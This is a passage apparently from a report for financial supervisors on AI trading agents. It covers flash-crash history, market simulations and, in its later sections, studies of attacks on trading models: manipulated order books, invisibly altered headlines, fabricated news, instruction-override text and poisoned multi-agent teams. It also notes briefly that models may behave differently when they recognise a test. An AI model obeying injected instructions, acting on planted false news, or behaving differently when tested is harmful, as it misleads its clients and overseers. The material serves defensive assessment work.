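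Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled the market that day. By 2:30 p.m. buy orders for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. Its program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

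High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, identified 16 such accounts from confidential records of every trade in the contract. Together, these accounts rarely held more than about 4,000 contracts, roughly 5% of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell. They bought about 3,300 and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 to reduce their risk. During those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, mostly buying and reselling. The mutual fund's program counted these trades as volume, so it sold faster.

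In the worst 14 seconds, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while their combined holding changed by only about 200. The regulators compared this to passing a hot potato. Buy orders in the book had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price recovered over the next 23 minutes, although the mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

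The fast traders did not then withdraw from the futures market, although popular accounts often say they did. The published version by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues finds that the fast traders' trading pattern did not change as prices fell. The withdrawal took place in individual shares, where many market makers' systems paused automatically after the sudden price moves. Staff had to check whether the data were wrong and whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and a significant number of firms stopped quoting altogether. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and some shares traded for a penny. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

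Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Their main evidence is that, on the three days before the crash, fast traders accounted for 34% of all purchases that took up another trader's standing offer, but 58% of those that used up the last 100 contracts at a given price before the price rose. The pattern for sales was similar. In quiet markets, taking the last contracts costs slower traders a little money and speeds up each price change by a fraction of a second. When most traders are selling, it removes the remaining buy orders just as other sellers need them. The regulator's data are closed to outsiders, so other researchers probably can't check these results.

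The episode is also a useful test of the square-root law. On the three previous days, the E-mini's price range averaged 1.54% and its volume averaged 2.4 million contracts. With these figures and Y set to 1, the law predicts that a sale of 75,000 contracts would lower the price by about 0.3%, but the price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. Other sellers account for part of the difference, and the speed of the sale probably accounts for more. Within the previous year, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a similarly sized order, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. The basic law has no term for how long an order takes, and volume and volatility from calm days did not indicate how little liquidity would remain.

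### Kohli's model of AI wealth advice

Few AI agents that manage clients' money trade at scale, so there are no records for them like those of 1987 and 2010. In October 2026, Kohli, an independent researcher, built a simulation to estimate what such agents might do. It combines selling rules with square-root price impact.

The market consists of 20 large US shares. Kohli cut their daily returns from 1990 to 2022 into blocks averaging 20 days and drew blocks at random to create new price histories. Thousands of simulated clients each have an agent that forms a view of every share, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Each view combines a part common to all providers, a part specific to one provider and a part specific to the client. The common part uses the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured. Half of the agents follow a volatility target. Three in ten halve their client's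 holdings after a 15% loss and restore them once the account has recovered half the loss. Clients also consult their agents more often after large market moves, so more trades happen sooner.

The agents' net orders move prices according to the square-root law, and 5% of the accumulated pressure fades each day. Kohli then measures tail liquidation, defined as the fall in the index that the agents themselves cause in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

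| Agents' share of the market | Tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 62 basis points |
| 5% | 141 basis points |
| 15% | 216 basis points |

A fifteenfold increase in share multiplies the damage by about three and a half, close to what a square-root relationship would give. Kohli found no critical share within this range that set off runaway selling, because the impact law limited it. When Kohli made impact proportional to sales and gave every agent a selling rule, raising the share from 5% to 20% increased tail liquidation from 308 to 1,052 basis points.

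Even in that harsher version, the estimated gain was only 0.06, which would turn a 3% fall into a 3.2% fall. Most of the damage in the model therefore comes from agents responding together to the same rise in volatility, and little comes from successive rounds of selling. The model may understate the danger in real markets because it moves in daily steps and so cannot reproduce a spiral that takes 13 minutes. Its agents also do not borrow, which removes the strongest selling rule in the earlier table.

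To separate the effect of speed from that of the advice, Kohli compared the agents with a robo-adviser, an older type of automated service. It used the same views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The agents caused between 1.47 and 1.90 times as much tail liquidation as the robo-adviser. It makes sense that the agents caused more, since staggered reviews spread the sales over a month, but the size of the difference is uncertain. At a 5% share the ratio is 1.82 ± 0.79, so the true figure could be anywhere from just above 1 to about 2.6.

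Ordinary volatility was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market, so it gave almost no warning. The warning index mentioned earlier therefore also uses trading flows. The remedies that worked best in the model changed how agents sell rather than which provider they use.

Most surprisingly, moving from many independent views to a single provider did not raise tail liquidation. Among agents that traded more boldly on their views, it fell from 205 to 144 basis points. Kohli attributes this to views mostly shifting money from one share to another, which leaves some shares with unmet buying and others with unmet selling. Under the square-root law, this imbalance softens the impact of the later sales that all agents make together. When Kohli replaced the square root with proportional impact, the apparent benefit of concentration largely disappeared. It is safer to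 conclude that concentration made little difference to the index, because the agents' views mainly affected which shares they held, not how much they held in total. The clients' long-term allocations keep most of their money in place, so the model leaves little room for a shared view that all shares are about to fall.

Kohli examined that case separately by feeding agents false bad news for five days. When the false news reached only one provider, the damage depended on that provider's size.

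| Who receives the false news | Largest fall it causes |
|---|---|
| A provider with 80% of agents | 105 basis points |
| A provider with 40% | 67 basis points |
| One of ten equal providers | 19 basis points |
| Every provider, with the market split as for consumer chatbots | 122 basis points |
| Every provider, with ten equal providers | 128 basis points |

Using several providers limits the harm when one fails, but it does not protect against a false report that they all read.

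Finally, Kohli replayed seven real market falls with the agents added. The figures below assume that they hold 10% of the market.

| Episode | Fall without agents | Change in the final fall | Largest fall caused by agents along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, Long-Term Capital Management | 25.3% | +253 basis points | 561 basis points |
| 2000–01, dot-com shares | 26.3% | +109 | 351 |
| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | −148 | 604 |
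| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | +178 | 343 |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | +88 | 312 |
| 2020, pandemic | 39.7% | +858 | 939 |
| 2022, bear market | 17.8% | −15 | 213 |

The agents did the most harm in 2020, when prices fell quickly and the selling rules all took effect near the bottom. In 2008 the decline lasted long enough for agents to sell early and start buying back before the lowest point. They therefore didn't deepen the trough, although they pushed prices down by as much as 604 basis points on the way there. The changes for 2018 and 2022 are within the margin of error.

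These replays add the agents to prices that already include the effects of real volatility-targeting funds, which Kohli notes may have managed up to $2 trillion. If AI agents replaced those funds, the extra fall would be smaller than the table shows. If the agents traded alongside them, total selling would be larger, but other investors might also respond. The model represents the rest of the market only through the impact formula, so nobody buys shares when they become cheap, and nobody sells ahead of the agents, as traders did in 1987.

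Most of the results average only three or four random runs, and the spread between runs is large. With agents holding 5% of the market, tail liquidation is 141 basis points in one set of runs and 195 in another. The ranking of fast and slow market falls is more credible than any single figure. Neither the ranking nor the figures should be applied to corporate bonds or shares in small companies, which are harder to sell than the 20 shares in the model.

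The agents also follow fixed rules, with random numbers in place of a language model's judgement. A real LLM might override its volatility target during a brief panic and keep its positions, or it might read the news and sell everything before any rule required it to.

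## Simulating a market of AI traders

Researchers study what real LLMs would do by connecting them to an artificial market and replaying the same events with and without AI. But many findings depend on how the researchers built the market, so an assessor should read the set-up before the results.

### Building the market

The market mechanism turns orders into prices. Ross and colleagues use a formula:

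new price = old price + δ × (purchases − sales) / number of traders

A low δ represents a liquid market and a high δ a thin one. This model takes little compute and is easy to analyse, but δ stays the same however much agents sell, so liquidity cannot vanish as it did in the E-mini market in 2010. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) instead uses an order book, in which orders can go partly unfilled and traders can cancel their quotes. LLMs respond too slowly for continuous trading, so agents trade in rounds, and the software shuffles the order in which their trades arrive. Shuffling is fair to the agents, but it removes the advantage of speed, so the simulation cannot reproduce a race to sell first.

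Simulated prices can look too efficient when the prompt gives agents the numbers they need to calculate fundamental value. Real investors disagree about value mainly because they don't know what future dividends will be. One of Lopez-Lira's sample prompts gives an expected dividend of $1.40 a round and an interest rate of 5%, and the agent correctly divides the dividend by the rate to get $28. In that prompt's price history, the share starts at $56 and trades at $28 a round later.

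The mix of agents and their starting wealth also matter. Lopez-Lira turns one model into a value investor, a momentum trader or a market maker by changing a few lines of instructions. Ross and colleagues gave their agents identical portfolios. They report that the agents therefore ran out of cash or shares at similar moments, and that this was the main source of behaviour shared across model families in their market. An assessor could easily mistake this shared behaviour for a property of AI. Drawing the starting portfolios at random would reduce the problem.

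The information the agents receive has a similar effect. If every agent reads the same headlines, they will behave more alike than firms that buy different data. If they see only prices, the simulation will miss errors caused by shared news.

The shocks determine which failures can occur. A jump in value tests how quickly prices adjust, and a false story tests how agents weigh evidence. Neither shock can cause a margin call if agents cannot borrow, and the rules in Lopez-Lira's sample prompt forbid borrowing and short selling.

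Noise traders, who buy and sell at random, are a common baseline without AI, but a weak one, because almost any trader that knows the fundamental value will improve on them. Rule-based value investors with the same information as the LLMs are a tougher baseline.

Cost limits the number of runs. With 20 agents and 100 rounds, each run takes 2,000 calls to a model. Three runs have an 86% chance of missing a crash that occurs in one run out of 20. The example requirement given earlier allowed one failure in 100 trials, and it would take about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that a market meets it. Small samples also make averages less precise. The 95% confidence interval for an average extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.4 with thirty.

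Finally, outcome measures can conflict. If an asset's value jumps from 100 to 120 and its price stays at 100, price volatility is zero but tracking error is 20, so the market would look perfect if volatility were the only measure.

### Sound and false information

Ross and colleagues simulated trading in a single asset for 100 rounds. The asset's value started at 100, rose to 120 at round 33 and fell to 90 at round 66. A market maker quoted a fixed spread of 0.5%, and the other traders were LLM agents and noise traders. Each agent saw the current price, recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a noisy estimate of the asset's value. The proportion of LLM agents among these traders ranged from 0 to 100%. Each run used only one model, so the experiment does not test whether mixing models helps.

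With sound information, tracking error fell steadily as the proportion of AI traders rose, for all three models tested. The models differed in how many shares they traded per unit of mispricing, which Ross and colleagues call λ. When every trader other than the market maker was an LLM, models with a higher λ had smaller tracking errors.

| Model | λ | Tracking error with an all-AI market |
|---|---|---|
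| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Much of this follows from the price formula. If LLMs make up a share s of the traders and each trades λ times the gap between value and price, then, ignoring noise, one round leaves

new gap = (1 − δ · s · λ) × old gap

With δ at an illustrative 0.25, an all-Gemini market closes 38% of the gap each round, while a market with a 20% Gemini share closes under 8%. The formula implies that the average error after a jump is roughly proportional to 1/λ. The three models come close to this, with λ times the error equal to 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4. The experiment shows that the models read the value signal correctly and trade on it, but a one-line trading rule would do the same. Bolder trading helps only while the market is liquid. With δ at 1.5, the same Gemini agents would turn an underpricing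 of $20 into an overpricing of $25, then an underpricing of $32, until they ran out of cash or shares.

In the second experiment, Ross and colleagues added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's prompt in every round. In the neutral version, these were generic and pointed in different directions. In the false version, all eight said that the value signal was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on the lower figure. Suppose the value has just risen to $120 and the price is still $100. If an agent believes the commentary, it estimates the value at $96 or less and sells a share when it should buy one.

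When the commentary was neutral, prices stayed closer to value than in the market of noise traders. When it was false, tracking error rose steeply as the share of AI traders grew, and reached five to seven times the baseline when all the traders were LLMs.

| Model | Orders in the right direction, neutral commentary | False commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
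| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

Sonnet, the most capable of the three on general benchmarks, did worst. This fits the trend in the panel experiment described earlier, but three models are too few to establish one. The percentages also don't account for order size, so a model can be right most of the time and still push the price in the wrong direction.

The multiple of five to seven is puzzling. Ross and colleagues say it is relative to a market with only noise traders. If the price began at 100 and random trades cancelled out, that market would have an average error of about 10. Agents that fully believed the commentary would hold the price 20–30% below value, giving an error of 21 to 31, or two to three times the baseline. Either prices fell well below even the false target, or the multiple refers to a lower baseline. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, particularly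 because each condition had only three runs, compared with five in the first experiment.

It is also unclear how much the models were deceived and how much they were obeying, because the commentary included an instruction. Lopez-Lira found that LLM traders followed their instructions even when doing so lost money. A news story that only reported bad earnings might have had less effect. But anyone who can place text in front of many trading agents could also include an instruction, and this kind of deliberate manipulation needs its own tests.

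### A run on a fund

In that market, agents affect each other only through the price. *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies investors who are linked more directly because they own shares in the same mutual fund.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty never leave, and the other 30 decide at the same time whether to redeem (cash in their share) or stay. Redeeming pays 1, but the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to raise it, because hurried sales fetch less. The remaining investors bear that cost. If W others redeem, an investor who stays receives

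(50 − 1.25 W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. With θ at 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, 1.00 if 20 do, and 0.79 if all 29 do. The best choice therefore depends on what an investor expects the others to do.

When θ is below 0.5, redeeming pays more even if everyone else stays. When θ is above about 0.76 (Anand and colleagues give 0.77), staying pays more even if everyone else redeems. Between those values there are two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody gains by changing their choice alone: all 30 stay, or all 30 redeem.

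Anand and colleagues replaced the investors with two kinds of AI. They trained 30 Q-learning programs together over 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. They also ran the experiment three times with an LLM, DeepSeek's R1, calling it separately for each investor with an identical prompt. Both kinds of AI made the right choice at extreme values of θ. Between those extremes, the Q-learners all switched from redeeming to staying at a θ of about 0.56, where staying pays 1 on average if each of the other investors is equally likely to stay or redeem.

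The LLMs instead made different choices at the same θ, with some redeeming and others staying. Anand and colleagues had another LLM classify the investors' written reasoning. At a θ of 0.55, investors who expected everyone to settle on the better outcome stayed, while those who expected a run, assumed even odds or planned for the worst case redeemed. Optimism became more common as θ rose. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but the split is visible in the decisions themselves. Small numerical differences between calls were enough to produce opposite choices, even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

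### The hot stove effect

The two kinds of AI differed most when Anand and colleagues added default risk. In this version, θ is the probability that the fund's investments pay off; otherwise, investors who stay receive nothing. The average payoff is the same as before, so investors who care only about the average should not change their behaviour. The LLMs barely changed theirs, but the Q-learners redeemed together even when θ was well above 0.77, and in one set of results they stopped only at around 0.85.

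The cause is a learning bias that psychologists call the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on any stove lid again. Because no later rewards follow a choice in this game, the Q-learning update reduces to a weighted average:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × payoff

Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying pays 2 four times out of five, so it pays 1.6 on average, compared with a certain 1 for redeeming. If the program's estimate for staying starts at 1.6, five defaults in a row reduce it to 1.44, 1.30, 1.17, 1.05 and 0.94. The estimate is now below 1, so the program switches to redeeming. After that, it receives the payoffs that would correct the estimate only when it chooses to stay at random. The training schedule makes random choices rarer over time, from every round at the start to fewer than one in a hundred at the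 end.

Shared ownership makes recovery harder because a default lowers the estimates of every investor who stayed. Once the other 29 redeem, staying pays only 1.31 when the fund succeeds, or 1.05 on average when defaults are included. If a program has correctly learned this average, one more default will push its estimate below 1 again. In the experiments with θ at 0.8, the Q-learners first learned to stay and later drifted back towards redeeming, sooner if they gave new results more weight.

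Anand and colleagues tested this explanation by reducing investors' losses in a default. When investors who stayed recovered 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the point at which the run stopped fell by about 0.2, to below the upper bound. The result also depends on the training schedule, since programs that kept experimenting at a constant rate would correct their estimates. Anand and colleagues consider constant experimentation unrealistic because experiments cost money, but a firm that trains its program in a simulator may spend little on them. A supervisor should therefore ask how the firm handles experimentation before assuming that its programs have this bias.

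### When agreement helps

Agreement between agents improved the market in the first Ross experiment and damaged it in the second because the quality of the information they shared differed. The Q-learners in the fund received no false information, but their agreement was still harmful because each had learned the same wrong lesson from experience.

The effect of disagreement also depends on the structure of the game. When too many traders sell a share, it becomes cheap, and a trader who disagrees can profit by buying it, which pulls the price back towards its value. In the fund, redemptions make it more attractive for others to redeem, so the investors do best if they all agree to stay. Disagreement is still better than all agreeing to redeem. With θ at 0.6 and 15 investors redeeming, those who stay still receive 1.07.

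In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of their research, Anand and colleagues suggest making LLM investors more predictable by giving each one its own slightly noisy estimate of θ. In the experiment, this led every LLM to reason that the others would redeem below some cutoff, as the theory of global games predicts. But the theory puts the cutoff at about 0.57 for this fund, so it predicts that most investors will still run when θ is between 0.50 and 0.57, even though they would all be better off staying. Noisy estimates did not help in the same way with the Q-learners, which redeemed more often than the theory predicts.

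An assessor therefore cannot use a high error correlation alone to judge whether a market is in danger. The assessor also needs to know whether the agents' shared information could be wrong, and whether one agent's exit gives the next more reason to leave.

### Project Logos

Central banks have started building their own simulation. In April 2026 the Bank of England told MPs it was using scenario analysis and simulations to test for herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, describes a joint effort by BIS, the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank.

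The project will compare LLM-based asset managers with rule-based ones as they divide money between investments under the same conditions. Rule-based managers are a better baseline than noise traders because they separate the effect of using an LLM from the effect of trading on information at all. The partners want to identify what makes agents' decisions correlated, how stress amplifies the correlation and which interventions change the agents' behaviour. They plan to produce a working prototype and a report. The project was still under way and had no results when BIS last updated the page in June 2026. Its focus on portfolio allocation suits questions about shared views and slow build-ups of similar positions, but probably not questions about crashes that unfold within minutes.

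### How far to trust a simulation

Small changes in wording can alter the result. When Anand and colleagues removed any mention of a fund or money from their prompt but kept the payoffs the same, fewer LLMs redeemed. They suspect that financial language brings out caution that the models learned in training. Describing the fund in ordinary prose instead of equations made little difference. Assessors should also vary the prompt, ideally using prompts from real trading firms, because a template that many firms copy could itself make their agents act alike.

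Researchers often check whether a simulated market is realistic by looking for patterns known from real markets. The survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) describes TwinMarket, a simulation that includes a news system and a social network and reproduces booms, crashes and frequent extreme price moves. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding LLM agents reproduced a pattern that conventional agents did not, in which shares trading close to their all-time high later earn lower returns. Such matches are useful but indirect evidence, because different kinds of behaviour can produce the same price pattern.

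Direct comparisons with people are less encouraging. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) put LLMs in a classic laboratory market where human traders tend to create bubbles. The LLMs mostly kept prices near fundamental value, and their strategies varied less than people's. Saxena and colleagues later found large bubbles with some models, so not all LLMs keep prices this stable. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) simulated a year of trading and found that agents' switches between trading styles only partly matched theories of human behaviour. These mismatches matter if LLMs are standing in for human investors, but less so if the aim is to learn how LLMs themselves trade.

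An LLM whose training text covers March 2020 may know how that month ended, so replaying it does not test how the model would handle an unfamiliar crash. Researchers can use events from after the model's training, or disguise names, dates and price levels. Ross and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the asset. Textbook knowledge is harder to remove. When Anand and colleagues gave LLMs private estimates, some explicitly recognised the problem as a global game. The prompt had explained how the estimates were generated, and Anand and colleagues expect more disagreement without that explanation. A model may also act differently if it recognises a test. In June, Breeden referred to evidence of such differences between testing and real use, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*.

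Fixed liquidity and agents that do not learn can bias a result in either direction. Ross's market maker kept its spread at 0.5% throughout the false commentary, when a real one would probably have widened it or withdrawn, making the fall worse. But no outside investor stepped in to buy a share trading far below its value, and no firm switched off a model that kept losing money. Either response would have limited the error. Researchers could let the spread grow with volatility and give each firm a loss limit, then check whether the results keep the same ranking.

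### What live trading could add

Live trading prevents AI models from relying on memory of past prices, because nobody knows what the next day's will be. JPMorgan's AI investing agents beat traditional portfolios in tests, but the bank's strategists cautioned that the tests were historical simulations and did not prove that AI could consistently outperform markets, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Says Its AI Investors Beat Traditional Portfolios in Tests*.

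Lopez-Lira's slides for *Can Large Language Models Trade?* mention LLM strategies already deployed with 50 million under management. That is far too little to move large markets, so these strategies' records can show what LLMs decide but not how the market responds when many of them trade together. The 2026 UK survey found only about two firms with broadly autonomous agents, which suggests real markets are still much closer to the 0% end of Ross's experiment than to the 100% end.

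Firms could still collect evidence now by running models in shadow mode, where a model receives live data and records the orders it would send without sending them. If several firms gave their records to a supervisor, the supervisor could measure how correlated the models' errors are on real prompts and data, including on days of market stress. The records could also be used to build realistic agents for a simulation.

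To learn how prices respond, researchers need changes in AI use that market conditions did not cause, such as a provider's outage. If a model stops working for two hours, researchers can compare shares that the model's users trade heavily with other shares, looking at spreads and volatility before, during and after the outage. They would need to know which firms used the model and for what, which the dependency inventory records.

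## Testing against rivals and false information

Most of the tests described so far assume that other traders don't react to the model. In a real market, some traders study a model's behaviour, profit from its predictable mistakes and occasionally feed it false information. Past prices don't reflect any of this because they were set before rivals could respond to the model. Accuracy on past data therefore tends to overstate future results.

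### What happens when rivals learn a strategy

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured the effect for 97 variables that academic papers found to predict share returns. Portfolios built on these variables earned 26% less on data from outside the period the original paper studied, and 58% less after publication. A strategy that earned 10% a year in the original paper would earn 7.4% on fresh data and 4.2% once other investors could read about it.

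McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that overfitting could explain, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the papers. Returns fell most for the strategies with the highest original returns. The size of the effect depends on the sample and method. Fortune (2012) reported a decline of only about 35% from an early draft that covered 82 variables. These figures predate LLMs that can read a paper and test its strategy within hours, which could make profits shrink faster.

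A firm's private model has no publication date, but rivals with similar data may find the pattern the model uses, or infer it from the firm's trades.

### Exploitability

The exploitability of a fixed strategy is what the best-informed opponent could gain from its presence in the market:

exploitability = max over all opponents of (profit with the strategy present − profit without it)

Suppose a fund runs its model at 3:45 p.m. and buys at 3:50 every day. The forecast is worth 6 basis points a trade and trading costs 4, so the fund earns 2. Rivals notice the pattern, buy at 3:49 and sell to the fund a minute later for 3 basis points more than it would otherwise have paid. The fund now loses 1 basis point a trade. Its forecast of the move from the 3:45 price to the next day's close is as accurate as before, so a validator who checks only the error rate will miss the loss.

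If the fund trades £100 million a day, the rivals turn its daily profit of £20,000 into a loss of £10,000 and collect £30,000 before their own costs. The fund's exploitability is at least £30,000 minus those costs. Any test gives only a lower bound because nobody can try every possible opponent, so failing to find a profitable opponent does not prove that none exists.

Random timing can make it unprofitable for a rival to guess when a fund will trade. If the fund picks one of ten minutes at random, a rival who guesses the minute gains 3 basis points one time in ten. If each wrong guess costs the rival 0.5 basis points, it loses 0.15 basis points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.15).

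But some rivals don't need to guess. *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech by Hall (2024) about AI and financial stability, describes high-frequency programs that send small orders to see how the market responds. Others first trade against a large institution's order, then quickly switch to trading in the same direction. Random timing gives less protection against these methods when an order takes hours to complete.

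### Trading against a fund that must sell

A rival can gain much more from a fund that is forced to sell. *Predatory Trading* (2005), by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen, models how traders who know that another trader has to sell will sell too, then buy back later at a lower price.

Suppose a fund must sell 100,000 bonds priced at £100, and each 10,000 bonds sold lowers the price by 40 pence. A predator borrows 50,000 bonds and sells them first, which lowers the price to £98. The fund then sells its bonds, which lowers the price to £94, and the predator buys back 50,000, which raises it to £96.

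| | Fund sells alone | Predator sells first |
|---|---|---|
| Fund's average price | £98 | £96 |
| Fund's proceeds | £9.8m | £9.6m |
| Lowest price | £96 | £94 |
| Final price | £96 | £96 |
| Predator's gain | none | £0.2m |

The predator's gain equals the fund's extra loss, and the final price is the same in both cases. The temporary low is what endangers the market. A second fund with a rule to sell after a 5% fall sells only when the predator is present. Its sales lower the price further and may force a third fund to sell. The market also loses a buyer when one would help most, because the predator could otherwise have bought the cheap bonds from the start.

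A failed attempt can cost the predator little. If the fund finds cash elsewhere and never sells, the predator sells and buys back at the same average price, £99, and loses only its trading costs. It loses more if good news or a large buyer raises the price before it buys back.

Automated selling rules make such trades easier to plan. A rival who knows how a volatility target works can estimate tomorrow's sales from today's public prices and a rough idea of how much money follows the rule. Hall worries that a trading program trained only to maximise profit could discover this kind of trade and learn to amplify shocks. The tendency might stay hidden on ordinary days, when nobody has to sell.

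### The false message of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, cite an estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. Prices recovered within minutes as denials spread, but anyone who sold near the low had already taken the loss. It is unclear how much of the selling was automated, and Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many programs were reading the feed.

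Some people spread false reports to profit from the resulting price change. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a case in which the people behind a false article about the company Farmland Partners had already bet that its share price would fall.

### Manipulated order books and headlines

A trading model can also receive misleading information through the order book, which anyone can alter by placing orders. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, using Nasdaq data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. They trained three types of model to predict whether a price would rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next ten seconds. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

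Goldblum and colleagues searched for orders that would mislead each model. For one neural network predicting Ford's price, these orders cut accuracy from 37% to 7%. They required about $24,000 of capital and made up 0.4% of the order book, whereas random orders worth more than $2 million cut accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. A model that handles random noise well can still be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. Predictions of Nvidia's price were harder to manipulate, and their accuracy fell by at most 8 percentage points.

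This attack required knowledge of the model and of how prices were about to move. In a more realistic version, the researchers computed one fixed pattern of orders in advance on one model and used it against another. For Ford, the pattern fooled the other models on 12% to 40% of the relevant cases that they had predicted correctly. The type of model that had best withstood the tailored orders in Ford was the easiest to fool with a pattern computed on another model, so a validator who ran only the tailored test would have ranked it safest. The experiment used simple models. It also replayed old data, so other traders could not react to the added orders. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) also found that a manipulated data stream could fool three trading algorithms, even when the attacker had no knowledge of the model.

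In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) simulated 14 months of trading by a system that combined a price forecast with a language model's reading of headlines. They altered headlines on a single day, in ways a human reader could not see. Cumulative returns fell by about 3.5% on average, and in the worst case the annual return fell by 17.7 percentage points. The attack also worked on other language models, both financial and general-purpose. The system usually remained profitable, so its owner might never have noticed the attack.

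### Fabricated news

Wang and Saxena tested ordinary-looking false news on an LLM agent that followed price trends in 15 US stocks. Their experiments covered roughly 10,000 decisions and compared what the agent did with and without the false item. In the main test, fabricated information changed 62% of decisions, while text that tried to override the agent's instructions changed 14%. When they repeated the decisions 150 times without the false item, none changed, so chance does not explain the result.

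A firm that tests only whether its agent resists hostile instructions would therefore miss the larger weakness, which is false news. The agent's job is to act on news, and it can act on a false report without breaking any rule. One false report changed every decision, but the same claim changed none after the researchers removed surface signs of credibility. Real breaking news has the same signs, so a filter that checks only the text of each item will have difficulty blocking false reports without also blocking real ones.

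The results also varied with the stock and with what the agent would otherwise have done. Average success ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. Fabricated technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would have done nothing, but only 12% when it would have bought.

The attack also worked on other models. False items mixed into the normal news feed changed 46% to 72% of decisions by four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Wang and Saxena had chosen the items that worked best on the original agent, so the average false story would probably change fewer decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every item that carried an explicit warning label, but changed 46% of its decisions when the same items looked like ordinary headlines. GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed 45% in a small test, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Stronger models have appeared since, and these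 rates may not apply to them.

For the market as a whole, it matters whether agents change their decisions together. In a separate test of 22 types of false event, 55% of decisions changed. But nearly half of the combinations of event and stock changed the decision every time, so in a group of identical agents, often all or none would react to a given story, rather than about half.

In a trading simulation, a piece of false information led an agent with $20,000 of buying power to place about $16,000 of orders. If 10,000 accounts used the same agent and all reacted the same way, they would place $160 million of orders in the same direction. For a share that trades $1.6 billion a day and has a daily volatility of 2%, the square-root law predicts a price move of 2% × √0.1, or about 0.6%. The move could be much larger if the orders arrived within seconds, as the 2010 flash crash showed.

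### Teams of agents and opponents that learn

Some firms may hope that agents will catch false information by checking each other. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested teams with three analyst agents on Bitcoin and four large US technology stocks during the first quarter of 2026. They corrupted a tenth of the news that one analyst read and counted how often this changed the team's decision to the one the attacker wanted. The table gives the results for teams built on GPT-4.1.

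| How the team decides | False news favours selling | False news favours buying |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% |
| One agent weighs all reports | 5.6% | 23.6% |
| Reports pass along a chain | 5.2% | 41.6% |
| Analysts revise after reading each other | 1.7% | 14.2% |

Voting almost eliminated false sell decisions but was the worst design against false buy decisions. On about 45% of the relevant days, at least one of the other analysts already favoured buying, so misleading one analyst was enough to create a majority for buying. The ranking of designs changed again with the Qwen3 family of models, where letting analysts revise their reports led to the highest rates of both false buy and false sell decisions. In a fuller version of the team, an attacker who could tamper with the input to the final risk manager succeeded at least 95% of the time.

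Wang and Saxena found that having an aggregator agent combine three analysts' reports cut the success rate from 75% to 9%, while letting the analysts debate left it at 74%. So team structure can help a lot, but a firm has to test its own combination of model and structure.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, built an opponent that learns which kinds of misinformation have changed a trading agent's decisions and uses them more often. Against one agent trading Bitcoin for 60 days, it changed 16 of 60 decisions (26.7%). It changed 13 (21.7%) without this learning, and 11 (18.3%) when the agent also received a summary of recent market data as a defence. The benefits of the learning and of the defence therefore both rest on very few decisions. The opponent could also change the agent's instructions, which someone who only publishes false news cannot do.

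### A test plan

Before any attack, an assessor should hold the model's version and instructions constant, then have it repeat its normal decisions to see how often they change by chance. The tests can then get progressively harder.

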